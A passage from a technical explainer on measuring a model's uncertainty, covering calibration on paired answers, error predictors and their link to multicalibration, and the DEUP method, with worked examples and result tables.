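Here P(y | y) is the probability that the second answer is y given that the first was y. The formula gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for coin A and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for coin B. These match the variances from the posterior, but they come from how often the answers agree.

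Johnson and colleagues train a model to make this calculation. Each training example has an input and two independent answers. The model predicts the first answer from the input, then predicts the second from the input and the first answer, and training minimises the ordinary log loss on the pair. The paper's title compares seeing the first answer to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't already know it. Once trained, the model can assess an answer y without a second expert. It computes the probability of y twice, first from the input alone and then from the input with y supplied as the first answer.

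They call a model second-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs it groups together, its forecast equals the average true probability and its reported variances and covariances equal those of the true probabilities. Their main theorem is that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when the forecasts and covariances derived from it are second-order calibrated. The calculation above shows one direction. The other holds because the averages and covariances determine the probability of every pair.

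For such a model, the reported variance equals the average squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, which is the excess risk under squared loss. This variance also limits how often the gap can be large. If the variance is 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the forecast for at least 95% of the inputs in the group.

The chance that y is an answer that never occurs at that input is also guaranteed to be at most 1 − P(y) / P(y | y). For heads on coin B, this limit is 1 − 0.5 / 1, or 50%, which is the actual chance that the coin has no heads side.

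A real model may not be calibrated on pairs, but held-out pairs can still measure its error. Let p̂ be any model's forecast that a yes-or-no outcome will be 1. Given the input, y₁ − p̂ and y₂ − p̂ are independent and both average θ − p̂, so

E[ (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) | x ] = (θ − p̂)²

The square of a single error would, on average, also include the noise, θ(1 − θ). The same algebra works for real-valued outcomes. In the earlier temperature example, the squared error averages 25, but the product of the errors on two independent outcomes would average 16, which is the excess risk. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct a model's variance estimates and build intervals for θ without assuming anything about the true relation. The guarantee holds for inputs drawn at random, not for any particular input.

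### Tests on images, text and navigation

CIFAR-10H contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each labelled by at least 50 people, so the fraction choosing each label is a good estimate of its true probability. Johnson and colleagues pretrained their networks on other images with three labels each, fine-tuned them on half of CIFAR-10H and tested them on the other half. The competing methods received the same pairs of labels, but with each label as a separate example. A harder version of the task scrambled the centre of each image and split each class at random into three.

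The table compares each method's average forecast of its own squared error with the actual squared error, both summed over classes. Epinet is a network that takes an extra random input to vary its predictions, and SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process.

| Method | Original: forecast | Original: actual | Harder: forecast | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
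| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's forecast of its own error did not change on the harder task, although its actual error nearly tripled. Pair training brought SNGP's forecasts close to its actual error on both tasks and left its accuracy on the original task at 94.9%.

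The language experiment used a small transformer with 19 million parameters, trained to make true statements about the digits of π in many different phrasings. A correct sentence can have a low probability because there are many ways to say the same thing. "That's eight", about a digit the model had learned, had a probability of 5.7%, which barely changed when the model was given that sentence as a first answer. For "That's the number six", about a digit it had not learned, the same step raised the probability from 1.0% to 3.3%, so the ratio of the original probability to the new one was 0.29.

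Across 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually at or slightly below the limit of one minus the ratio. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few exceeded 10,000, mostly for malformed or wrong sentences. Johnson and colleagues therefore kept the statements whose ratios were closest to 1. For the same number of statements kept, this left no more false ones than ranking statements by probability or by how many other samples had the same meaning.

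In the navigation task, a model with 85 million parameters imitated experts who took shortcuts across a frozen lake while avoiding one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model saw it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, a filter that rejected any path whose ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 removed the paths across the lake and kept those around it. When the patch was visible, the filter accepted safe shortcuts but occasionally rejected a safe path. The evidence is a set of sample paths, not a measured success rate.

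Uncertainty about the hidden patch's location would normally count as noise, because the model's input does not include that location. In pair training, it counts as ignorance because both demonstrations in a pair come from a lake with the patch in the same place. If the patch moved between the two demonstrations, the uncertainty would count as noise. The person collecting the pairs therefore decides what counts as noise by choosing what to hold fixed within each pair.

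### Estimating the noise directly

The spread of repeated answers around their own average underestimates the noise, because that average is fitted to the same answers. Multiplying by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of answers, removes the bias. If a fraction p̄ of K yes-or-no answers are "yes", the estimate is

noise = K/(K − 1) · p̄(1 − p̄)

This follows from how Johnson and colleagues estimate θ² in their evaluation. They use the fraction of pairs of different annotators in which both chose the label, and subtracting that fraction from p̄ gives the formula. With two answers to a question where θ = 0.5, the uncorrected value is 0 when the answers agree and 0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0.125. Doubling that average gives the correct value, 0.25. With 50 answers, the correction is only 2%.

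For two real-valued answers, the corrected estimate is (y₁ − y₂)²/2. One such estimate is very imprecise, so Lahlou and colleagues pool information across many inputs by training a model to predict, for each input, the squared difference between its two answers.

These estimates require independent answers. For a calibrated regression model trained on pairs, Foglia and colleagues prove that the covariance between the two predicted answers equals the variance of the true means within a group, which is 9 for the inputs 3 and −3. If each pair instead repeats a single outcome, the covariance equals the total variance, so all the noise is counted as ignorance. Annotators who confer would cause a milder form of this error.

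### More than two answers

Pairs of answers reveal only the mean and variance of θ within a group. Suppose that in one group of scans, θ is 0 for half and 0.4 for the rest. In another, θ is 1 for one scan in 17 and 0.15 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, so pairs of answers can't distinguish them. With three answers per scan, all three are "yes" 3.2% of the time in the first group and 6.2% in the second.

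Ahdritz and colleagues generalise second-order calibration to k answers, which recover the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ. As k grows, this approaches higher-order calibration, in which the model's predicted distribution over θ matches the actual distribution within each group. The estimated noise then equals the average true noise of the inputs in the group. With two possible outcomes, k answers guarantee this match to within a distance of 1/√k, so a distance of 0.1 takes 100 answers. Two answers are enough if noise is measured by variance, because θ(1 − θ) contains only θ and θ², but entropy generally needs more.

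They tested this by grouping CIFAR-10H images by an ordinary classifier's top class and confidence. They used half the images to estimate the distribution of answers in each group and the other half for testing. The error in the estimated noise fell as k increased, and using more than two answers clearly helped. Images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people found easy, while those with the highest share of noise were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures. The method needs more data as the number of possible sets of answers grows. With ten classes, there are 55 possible sets of two answers and 92,378 sets of ten.

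Pairs of answers can also correct an existing model without retraining it. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee et al., 2026) fits one curve to the first answer and another to the product of both answers, using the model's reported mean and variance as inputs. The curves estimate the averages of θ and θ², which give a corrected variance. The method first adds a little random noise to the model's outputs, because without some smoothing or grouping, no amount of data guarantees an accurate estimate of the calibration error.

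In one synthetic test, Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on only 24 examples, so that the ensemble's variance was almost useless. Correcting it with 20,000 pairs raised its correlation with the true variance from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. Another test used real crowd workers' votes on the sentiment of messages about weather, and the task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. The corrected model found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 when only the mean was corrected and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. However, they designed the model's scores for this test so that neither score was informative alone, and the advantage could be smaller with an ordinary model.

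### Joint predictions at different inputs

Osband and colleagues proposed judging models by their joint predictions, which are the probabilities a model assigns to combinations of outcomes at several inputs. Joint predictions show how much an outcome at one input should change the forecast at another. In the earlier comparison, a label at x = 1 greatly changes the straight-line model's prediction at x = 5 but hardly changes the Gaussian process's prediction there.

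Johnson and colleagues point out that many neural networks do not define a joint distribution over different inputs, and that pair training does not provide one. Pair training measures how far a model's forecasts are from the truth, whereas joint predictions measure how quickly the model could learn from new outcomes. Osband and colleagues trained Epinet on single outcomes. They argue that this produces good joint predictions, but their argument assumes that the data come from a distribution of a known form. Epinet's low forecasts of its own error on CIFAR-10H suggest that this assumption matters.

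### Why a loss on single outcomes is not enough

Some networks output a whole distribution Q over θ, and their designers hoped that an ordinary loss would teach them how wide to make it. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that common losses of this kind fail. Under squared loss, with m as the mean of Q, the average loss on an outcome y is

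E_Q[ (θ − y)² ] = (m − y)² + Var_Q(θ)

Any spread in Q adds to the loss, so zero variance always minimises it. After a single coin toss, the network that minimises this loss outputs complete certainty about θ. The same is true of every convex loss, including log loss.

A common remedy is to add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving Q away from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues require the reported uncertainty to fall on average as the number of tosses grows, and to vanish in the limit. They prove that the first requirement fails if λ is too small and the second fails if λ is too large. Their proofs leave open whether some values in between could satisfy both.

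They also simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of Q, which is 9.97 when Q is uniform. The entropy was already 0 after 10 tosses with λ = 0.00001, but still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses with λ = 10. A coin with a 5% chance of heads gave almost the same figures, so the reported uncertainty mostly reflected the choice of λ. On CIFAR-10H, a network trained with a loss of this type predicted a squared error of 0.053 when the actual value was 0.430.

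Repetition alone does not solve the problem, because the coin in this proof is already tossed many times. The loss has to score two answers together. On a single toss, the right forecasts for coins A and B both have an expected log loss of 1 bit. On a pair of tosses of coin B, the expected loss is 1 bit if the model gives two heads and two tails a probability of one half each, and 2 bits if it treats the tosses as independent and fair. A model can therefore lower its loss on pairs by distinguishing the coins.

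Pair training also changes what the model estimates. Bengs and colleagues argue that θ has no true distribution at a single input, because it is one fixed number there. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) repeats the point that nobody can observe samples from such a distribution. But θ varies across the inputs that a model groups together, which affects how often paired answers agree.

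This variation differs from the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. If a coin is tossed only twice and lands heads both times, the best-fitting pair forecast gives two heads a probability of 1, so the estimated variance is zero. A posterior based on a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads would still be uncertain. Pair training works only with enough data to calibrate the pair forecasts, and it doesn't prevent overconfidence far from that data. In a one-dimensional test by Johnson and colleagues, the network's estimates correctly showed where it had failed to fit a rapidly varying function, but were overconfident outside the range of its training inputs.

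### Where repeated answers are available

Many outcomes happen only once, such as the next day's temperature or, in an example from Ahdritz and colleagues, a patient's health outcome. A second doctor's opinion of a scan is another sample of medical opinion, not of what happens to the patient, so a model trained on pairs of these opinions learns how doctors' answers vary.

Repeated answers are easier to get from crowd workers, from laboratory experiments that researchers can rerun, or from a large model whose outputs train a smaller one. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of answers only for fine-tuning, and the correction methods need pairs only for a calibration set. Even then, each extra answer uses money that could have paid for a label on a new input. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide a labelling budget between repeated answers and new inputs.

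## When a second model can predict errors the first does not report

Computing the loss on a prediction requires only one outcome, not repeated answers. Given many such losses, a second model, called an error predictor, can learn where the first tends to be wrong. This is an ordinary regression problem in which each training example pairs an input x with ℓ(y, p(x)), the loss of a fixed model p. Training minimises the average squared gap between that loss and the error predictor's output, e(x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough error predictor, the best e(x) is the average loss at x, which is the pointwise risk.

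The error predictor has to be fitted to out-of-sample losses. A model that has memorised its training labels has almost no loss on them, so a predictor fitted to those losses would predict almost no error anywhere.

Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, trained a second model to predict the errors of COMET, a neural network that scores translations. On English–Russian test sets, the second model predicted larger errors for TED talks, which were unlike COMET's training data, than for news, which was similar. An ensemble and a network with dropout instead predicted larger errors for news.

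### The loss a forecast already implies

A model that outputs probabilities already implies an estimate of its own loss. Suppose it gives an outcome of 1 the probability p. If that forecast is right, the squared loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise, which averages

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Under log loss, the corresponding self-estimate is the entropy of the forecast. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use the self-estimate as the baseline that an error predictor has to beat. They define an error predictor's advantage as the reduction in mean squared error compared with this baseline:

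advantage = E[ (ℓ − p(1 − p))² ] − E[ (ℓ − e)² ]

If the true probability is θ, the expected squared loss is

R = p(1 − p) + (θ − p)(1 − 2p)

The second term is the error in the self-estimate. For example, if p is 0.8 and θ is 0.7, the self-estimate is 0.16 but the expected loss is 0.22.

Whether an error predictor can find this discrepancy depends partly on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of information:

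- A prediction-only error predictor receives p(x) and nothing else.
- An input-aware one also receives the features that the original model used.
- A representation-aware one receives a further description of the input as well. This can be internal, such as the activations in the original model's last layers, or external, such as the output of a different model or a doctor's notes.

A powerful enough error predictor could recompute the original model's internal activations from the input, so access to them mainly helps a predictor that is much simpler than the original model. External information can add something that the input doesn't contain. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier may have patient histories that the developer never saw.

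### A model that looks calibrated

Suppose a classifier predicts a 0.8 chance of recovery for every patient. Half the patients are young and half are old, and 95% of the young patients and 65% of the old ones recover. Overall, 80% recover, so the classifier is calibrated.

| | True rate | Self-estimated loss | Expected loss | Noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.0475 | 0.0225 |
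| Old patients | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 |
| All patients | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.1375 | 0.0225 |

A prediction-only error predictor gets the same input, 0.8, for every patient, so the best it can do is predict a loss of 0.16 for all of them. An input-aware predictor can use age to predict 0.07 for young patients and 0.25 for old ones. The self-estimate differs from the expected loss by 0.09 in both groups, so the input-aware predictor's advantage is 0.09², or 0.0081.

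Using age reduces the mean squared error in predicting losses from 0.0576 to 0.0495, or by 14%. Most of the error remains because a single patient's loss is 0.04 after a recovery and 0.64 otherwise, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. An error predictor can therefore find a serious fault in a classifier and still predict individual losses poorly.

### Multicalibration

The classifier fails a stricter test called multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, which may overlap. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates the need for it with a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If those patients are rare, they hardly affect the overall calibration error.

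A general way to write the test uses a weight function c, with values between −1 and 1, that picks out part of the population. The model passes if

E[ c(X) · (Y − p(X)) ]

is close to zero for every c in a chosen collection. If c is 1 for young patients and 0 for old ones, the result in the example is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so the classifier fails.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that an error predictor can have an advantage exactly when the original model has a matching failure of multicalibration. Under squared loss, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. For either outcome,

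ℓ − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

Let d be the gap between the error predictor's output and the self-estimate. Substituting both into the definition of advantage gives

advantage = 2·E[ d(1 − 2p)(y − p) ] − E[ d² ]

The last term can only reduce the advantage, so if the advantage is positive, the first expectation is at least half the advantage. That expectation is the multicalibration test with the weight c = d(1 − 2p), so the error predictor identifies a group of inputs on which the forecasts are systematically wrong.

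Conversely, suppose the first expectation equals a positive number β for some d between −1 and 1. An error predictor that outputs p(1 − p) + βd then has an advantage of 2β² − β²E[d²], which is at least β². In the example, d is −0.09 for young patients and 0.09 for old ones, 1 − 2p is −0.6, and β is 0.0081.

Over a class of error predictors, the largest violation is at least half the largest advantage. If the class also includes mixtures of each error predictor with the self-estimate, the largest violation is at most the square root of the largest advantage. The theorem holds for every proper loss, one whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

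The kind of failure depends on the error predictor's inputs. If the error predictor uses only the model's prediction and still predicts the model's errors better than the model's own estimate does, the model is miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. If it does so using the input features, the model is miscalibrated within groups that those features can define. If it uses a representation, the model is miscalibrated within groups that the representation can define.

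So finding an advantage is about as hard as auditing a model for multicalibration, and standard regression software can do the audit without anyone listing the suspect groups beforehand.

### The blind spot at one half

The weight 1 − 2p is zero when p is 0.5. At that forecast, the squared loss is 0.25 whether the outcome is 0 or 1, so the self-estimate is always exactly right. If a model forecasts 0.5 for everyone and 90% of the outcomes are 1, its excess risk is 0.16, but no error predictor could predict its loss better than the self-estimate does.

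The signal is also weak when the forecast is near 0.5. If the forecast is 0.55 and a group's true rate is 0.15 higher or lower, the group's expected loss differs from the self-estimate by only 0.015. The second model's advantage is 0.000225, which is 1/36 of its advantage from the same miss at a forecast of 0.8.

Log loss doesn't help, because a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of one bit whichever outcome occurs. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) lists 0.5 as the neutral point of both squared loss and log loss. Gollakota and colleagues suggest predicting several losses with different neutral points. For example, adding 0.2 to the squared loss whenever the outcome is 1 leaves the best forecast unchanged but moves the neutral point to 0.6. For the model that always forecasts 0.5, the model's own estimate of the new loss is 0.35, while the actual average is 0.43, so an error predictor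 could detect the fault.

### Tests of the link

Gollakota and colleagues tested the relationship on two public datasets, one about credit-card defaults and the other about bank marketing. They used features such as occupation, education and gender to define 13 subgroups in the credit-card data and 15 in the bank data, and measured a model's multicalibration error as its worst calibration error in any subgroup. After training six kinds of classifier, they fitted four kinds of input-aware error predictor to the classifiers' squared losses: a decision tree, boosted trees, a support vector machine and a neural network.

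The advantage rose with the classifier's multicalibration error for every error predictor tested. A separate analysis of each subgroup used only a neural network as the error predictor. For naive Bayes, support vector machine and decision tree classifiers, which were poorly calibrated, the advantage was larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forest and neural network classifiers, it was negligible even within subgroups.

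The theorem guarantees a link only for weights derived from the error predictors, so the experiments add evidence that calibration error in ordinary demographic groups follows the same pattern. The experiments use two small tabular datasets, so they are limited evidence of how common such failures are elsewhere.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ran a similar test on images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 80% of each training set and used the other 20% to fit a small error predictor. It used the 512 activations in the network's penultimate layer to predict whether the network's top answer was wrong. The baseline was one minus the network's highest class probability.

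They tracked how the advantage changed after the first pass through the training data. For an ordinary network, it stayed near zero on CIFAR-10 but grew substantially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on a dataset of car models. Rescaling the network's probabilities with a single temperature setting did not remove this growth. For an ensemble of five networks, the advantage stayed close to zero on all three datasets. The measurements start from the first pass, so they show how the advantage developed during training, not its absolute size.

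### Networks with an error head

Some networks have two output layers, or heads, that share an internal representation. One makes the main prediction and the other estimates the error in that prediction. Segment Anything, an image model that outlines objects, has a head that estimates the quality of each outline. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) trains a confidence head jointly with the head that predicts emissions. The confidence head's target is close to 1 when the emissions error is small.

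For a classifier, the theorem implies that if the error head has a lasting advantage, the main prediction can be improved. In the patient example, the expected loss of 0.07 determines the true rate, because 0.16 + (θ − 0.8)(−0.6) = 0.07 only if θ = 0.95. The expected loss of 0.25 gives 0.65 in the same way. Replacing 0.8 with these two forecasts lowers the average loss from 0.16 to 0.1375. The new self-estimates, 0.0475 and 0.2275, equal the expected losses, so the error head no longer has an advantage.

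With real data, the correction usually takes many steps. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for the largest violation, adjusts the predictions to reduce it, and repeats.

An error head can still be useful during training by revealing regions where the main head is miscalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The discriminator helps the generator improve, but ideally can no longer detect generated images by the end of training.

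The argument relies on the outcome being yes-or-no, so that one number determines both the forecast and its self-estimated loss. In regression, a network can predict the mean perfectly and still get the noise variance wrong. Suppose it reports a variance of 5 everywhere, but the true variance is 1 at half the inputs and 9 at the rest. An error head could learn the difference. The reported variance would need correcting, but changing the predicted mean would not help.

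Detecting an error in a language model's written answer also does not supply the correction. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, froze a two-billion-parameter language model and trained a linear error head with 2,305 parameters on its last hidden state. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The head scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Classifiers that received only the text of the passage, question and answer also reached 80%, so the internal representation gave the linear head useful information.

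The head's raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.16, no better than predicting the average success rate for every answer. Its training had put less weight on correct answers, which made the scores too low. After rescaling, the error fell to 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the rescaled token probabilities.

An internal representation may also lack the information an error head needs at the time the head reads it. In *Local or Escalate?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a linear error predictor to read the hidden states of a speech model as it began to answer. The predictor scored 0.81 on specific but wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.47 on slips in multi-step reasoning. Waiting for two more chunks of the answer raised its average score on outside question sets from 0.755 to 0.791, which suggests that some evidence appears only as the answer develops.

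### Ignorance and unfamiliar data

An error predictor estimates total loss, and the theorem does not separate that loss into noise and excess risk. In the patient example, old patients have more than three times the expected loss of young patients, but the excess risk is 0.0225 in both groups. Someone who used predicted loss alone to decide where to collect more data would favour the old patients, although the classifier's forecast is equally far from the true probability in both groups.

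An error predictor's lack of advantage does not rule out ignorance either. The self-estimate can match the expected loss whether the outcomes are random or follow a pattern that neither the classifier nor the error predictor has found, as with the X-rays that a model could not tell apart. Gollakota and colleagues note that rigorously distinguishing these cases requires going beyond the standard setting of one label per input.

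The theorem also assumes labelled examples from the distribution on which the error predictor will be used. Alves and Vermeersch tested their error head without such examples by applying it, unchanged, to six new question-answering datasets. The language model's own accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. The head still ranked answers better than the alternatives, but among answers it scored above 0.5, the share that were correct fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen using labels from the new datasets, the head could accept only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, compared with 62.1% on the original data.

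The original model can also change as it learns from new examples. Its losses then change, and an error predictor fitted to the old losses becomes out of date unless the predictor also accounts for the training data.

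## Why an error predictor must take the training data into account

Suppose the outcome at some input is 1 with probability 0.9, and a model that has seen no examples predicts 0.5. Its expected squared loss is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is excess risk. The model then sees 98 outcomes at this input, and 88 of them are 1. With a uniform prior, its prediction after k outcomes is

(1 + number of 1s) / (2 + k)

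The prediction is now 89/100, or 0.89, and the excess risk is (0.89 − 0.9)² = 0.0001.

Suppose someone fitted an error predictor before the 98 outcomes arrived, with the input as its only feature. It still predicts a loss of 0.25. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.16, which is 1,600 times the real excess risk. No function of the input alone can return 0.16 before training and 0.0001 afterwards, because the input is the same both times. Excess risk depends on the input x and the training set D together:

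ER(x, D) = R(h_D, x) − A(x)

Here h_D is the predictor that results from training on D. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) likewise writes epistemic uncertainty as E(x, D).

An error predictor that also received the number of outcomes could do much better. It would learn to predict 0.00095, the average excess risk at this input over repeated samples of 98 outcomes. This is close to the posterior variance after 88 ones in 98 outcomes, which is 0.00097. The predictor could not learn the value of 0.0001, because that value reflects a lucky sample.

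### Predicting the loss and subtracting the noise

Lahlou and colleagues built DEUP, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, to estimate excess risk from observed errors. When the training set is fixed, the method has four steps:

1. Train the main predictor h on the training set.
2. Compute its loss on each example in a separate held-out set.
3. Fit an error predictor e(x) to those losses by minimising squared error.
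4. Report u(x) = e(x) − a(x), where a(x) is an estimate of the noise.

The noise estimate a(x) is zero if the outcomes are known to be noiseless. Otherwise it can come from repeated answers or from the known margin of error of a laboratory instrument. If no estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and treat the whole predicted loss as a cautious estimate of ignorance. This ranks inputs well enough if the noise is about the same everywhere. It would fail for the young and old patients in the earlier example, who had equal excess risk but very different noise.

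A noise estimate computed from a posterior also depends on the training data. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the estimate converges to the true noise as the posterior concentrates on the truth. In the opening example, the estimate starts at 0.167 and falls to 0.097 after 98 outcomes, while the true value is 0.09.

Because e and a are separate estimates, their difference can be negative, as it sometimes was when Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on noisy data. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), which adapts DEUP to models that rank stocks, replaces negative values with zero. This makes the estimates usable but biases them upwards. If the true excess risk is zero and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low, the adjusted estimate averages 0.025.

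### Why errors on training examples mislead

Training errors can be far lower than errors on new outcomes even if the model has not memorised its training labels. Suppose least squares fits p weights to n examples, the true relation is linear, and the noise variance is σ². The expected average squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the training outcomes and σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes at the same inputs.

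With 100 examples, 50 weights and a noise variance of 1, the training error is 0.5 and the error on new outcomes is 1.5. Subtracting the noise variance from the training error gives an excess risk of −0.5, but the true value is 0.5. The model has fitted part of the noise in the training outcomes, so they look easier to predict than new ones.

A simulation in *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) shows that the problem gets worse as models become more flexible. It used a fitted model to help estimate a quantity from labelled data, and compared the reported standard error with the actual spread over 200 repetitions. When the same data served for fitting and for computing the standard error, the results were:

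| Fitted model | Actual spread | Reported standard error | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | 0.0449 | 0.0491 | 95.5% |
| Decision tree, depth 5 | 0.0470 | 0.0422 | 93.0% |
| Decision tree, depth 10 | 0.0507 | 0.0318 | 79.0% |

Cross-fitting made the intervals approximately valid again. It divides the data into folds, trains a model on all but one fold, computes that model's errors on the remaining fold, and repeats until every example has an error from a model that was not trained on it. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) observes that several recent methods change the training loss of networks that predict both a mean and an error scale, but still estimate both from the same examples.

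DEUP can make some use of training errors. Lahlou and colleagues give the error predictor a feature that is 1 if the example was in the main predictor's training set and 0 otherwise, so it can learn that errors are low at training points without assuming they are low elsewhere. This works best when outcomes have no noise. If a model memorises a noisy outcome, its loss on that outcome is zero, but its expected squared loss on a new outcome at the same input is twice the noise variance.

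### Training on pairs of inputs and datasets

In active learning and similar settings, the learner chooses an input, observes its outcome, adds the example to the training set and retrains. The learner can compute the loss on each new example before training on it, which gives an out-of-sample error. The error predictor can learn from these errors, so it needs no separate held-out set, but it has to stay accurate as the main predictor changes.

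Suppose the learner starts with N₀ examples and now has M. Let D_N be the first N examples and h_N the predictor trained on them. The ideal training set for the error predictor pairs every later example with every earlier predictor:

{ ((xᵢ, D_N), ℓ(yᵢ, h_N(xᵢ))) : N₀ ≤ N < i ≤ M }

The same input can appear in this set many times, each time with a different dataset and loss, so the error predictor can learn the effect of more data. With 6 initial examples and 50 new ones, there are 1,275 pairs, and computing them all at the end would require storing 50 versions of the main predictor. Lahlou and colleagues instead score each new example only with the predictor in use when it arrives, so they get 50 pairs and don't need to store old versions.

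They also replace the dataset with a few numbers that describe its relation to x. They call these "stationarizing features", because they let one error predictor remain valid while the main predictor changes. A version of DEUP can use any of these:

- the input x itself
- the logarithm of the estimated density of training inputs near x
- the logarithm of the variance at x of a Gaussian process or ensemble trained on the current data
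- the feature that records whether x is in the training set

In the opening example, the count of outcomes served as the density. However, density does not capture how noisy the labels are. If a learner averages 50 labels at an input, its average excess risk is 0.0008 when the noise variance is 0.04 but 0.02 when the noise variance is 1, even though the density is the same. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty due to scarce training points from uncertainty due to noisy labels, since the remedy for the first is more points and for the second is cleaner labels or better features. A model variance can reflect both, provided that the model producing it accounts for where the labels are noisy.

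At the start there are no new examples to learn from, so DEUP can pre-fill the error predictor's training set using a form of cross-validation. It splits the initial data into K parts, trains a temporary predictor on K − 1 of them, and records its losses on the part left out. It also recomputes the density and variance from the same K − 1 parts, so each loss is matched with a description of the data its predictor was trained on. The matching matters because the temporary predictors have less data than the final one and usually make larger errors.

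*GeoQ* (2026) applies a similar idea to fast approximations of scientific simulations. For each held-out input, it finds nearby training inputs, called anchors, from the other folds. It then trains a model to predict how the error grows between the anchors and the held-out input. At deployment, the errors at the anchors are known, so the model only has to predict the growth.

Bengs and colleagues object that there is no true distribution over an outcome's probability for a network to match. These methods avoid that objection because they estimate excess risk, which has a true value once the predictor is fixed. Nobody can observe that value directly, but each out-of-sample loss is a noisy measurement of excess risk plus aleatoric uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues say that conditioning on the dataset addresses the criticism. It lets the error predictor distinguish 10 coin tosses from 10,000,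 though its estimate still depends on how well the chosen features describe the data.

### How well DEUP worked

Lahlou and colleagues first tested DEUP on the task of finding an unknown function's maximum with few evaluations. At each step, a rule called expected improvement picks the input whose value is expected to exceed the best so far by the most, so it favours inputs with a high prediction or high uncertainty. The first function had one input and many local maxima, and each of five runs began with six known points. The error predictor received the input x and a Gaussian process variance.

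A search guided by the Gaussian process alone tended to get stuck, needed more than 50 further steps on average to find the maximum, and did worse than choosing points at random. An ensemble of three networks and a network with dropout also got stuck. On this function and on a two-dimensional one, DEUP was the only method that consistently found the maximum within 56 evaluations.

On a ten-dimensional function, DEUP again found the maximum consistently in three runs, while the Gaussian process got stuck. The error predictor's only input here was the Gaussian process's variance, so it only learned to convert that variance into an expected error. When Lahlou and colleagues added x as an input, the error predictor overfitted and the search got worse. They also combined DEUP with TuRBO, a search method that fits several local Gaussian processes. With 120 evaluations, the combination beat TuRBO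 alone, especially in higher dimensions. All these tests used artificial, noiseless functions and a small number of runs.

The reinforcement learning test used CartPole, in which a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. A network estimated the future reward of each action, and an error predictor used the log-density of the current state to predict that network's errors. Adding the predicted error to the estimated reward encouraged the program to try actions whose value was uncertain. Averaged over five runs, DEUP reduced regret, the reward lost by not acting optimally, faster than random exploration, dropout or a bootstrapped ensemble. Lahlou and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it is unclear whether the result holds in more complex environments.

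"DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested how well uncertainty estimates ranked their losses on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. To create unfamiliar examples for the error predictor, the researchers trained temporary classifiers on eight of the ten classes and recorded their losses on the other two. With ResNet-18 as the classifier, DEUP's rank correlation with the actual loss was 0.426, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.287 for dropout. DEUP and the ensemble both scored 0.933 at separating house numbers from ordinary test images, where 0.5 is chance.

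The choice of features made a large difference to the rank correlation:

| Features of the error predictor | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Density, variance and training-set membership | 0.426 | 0.465 |
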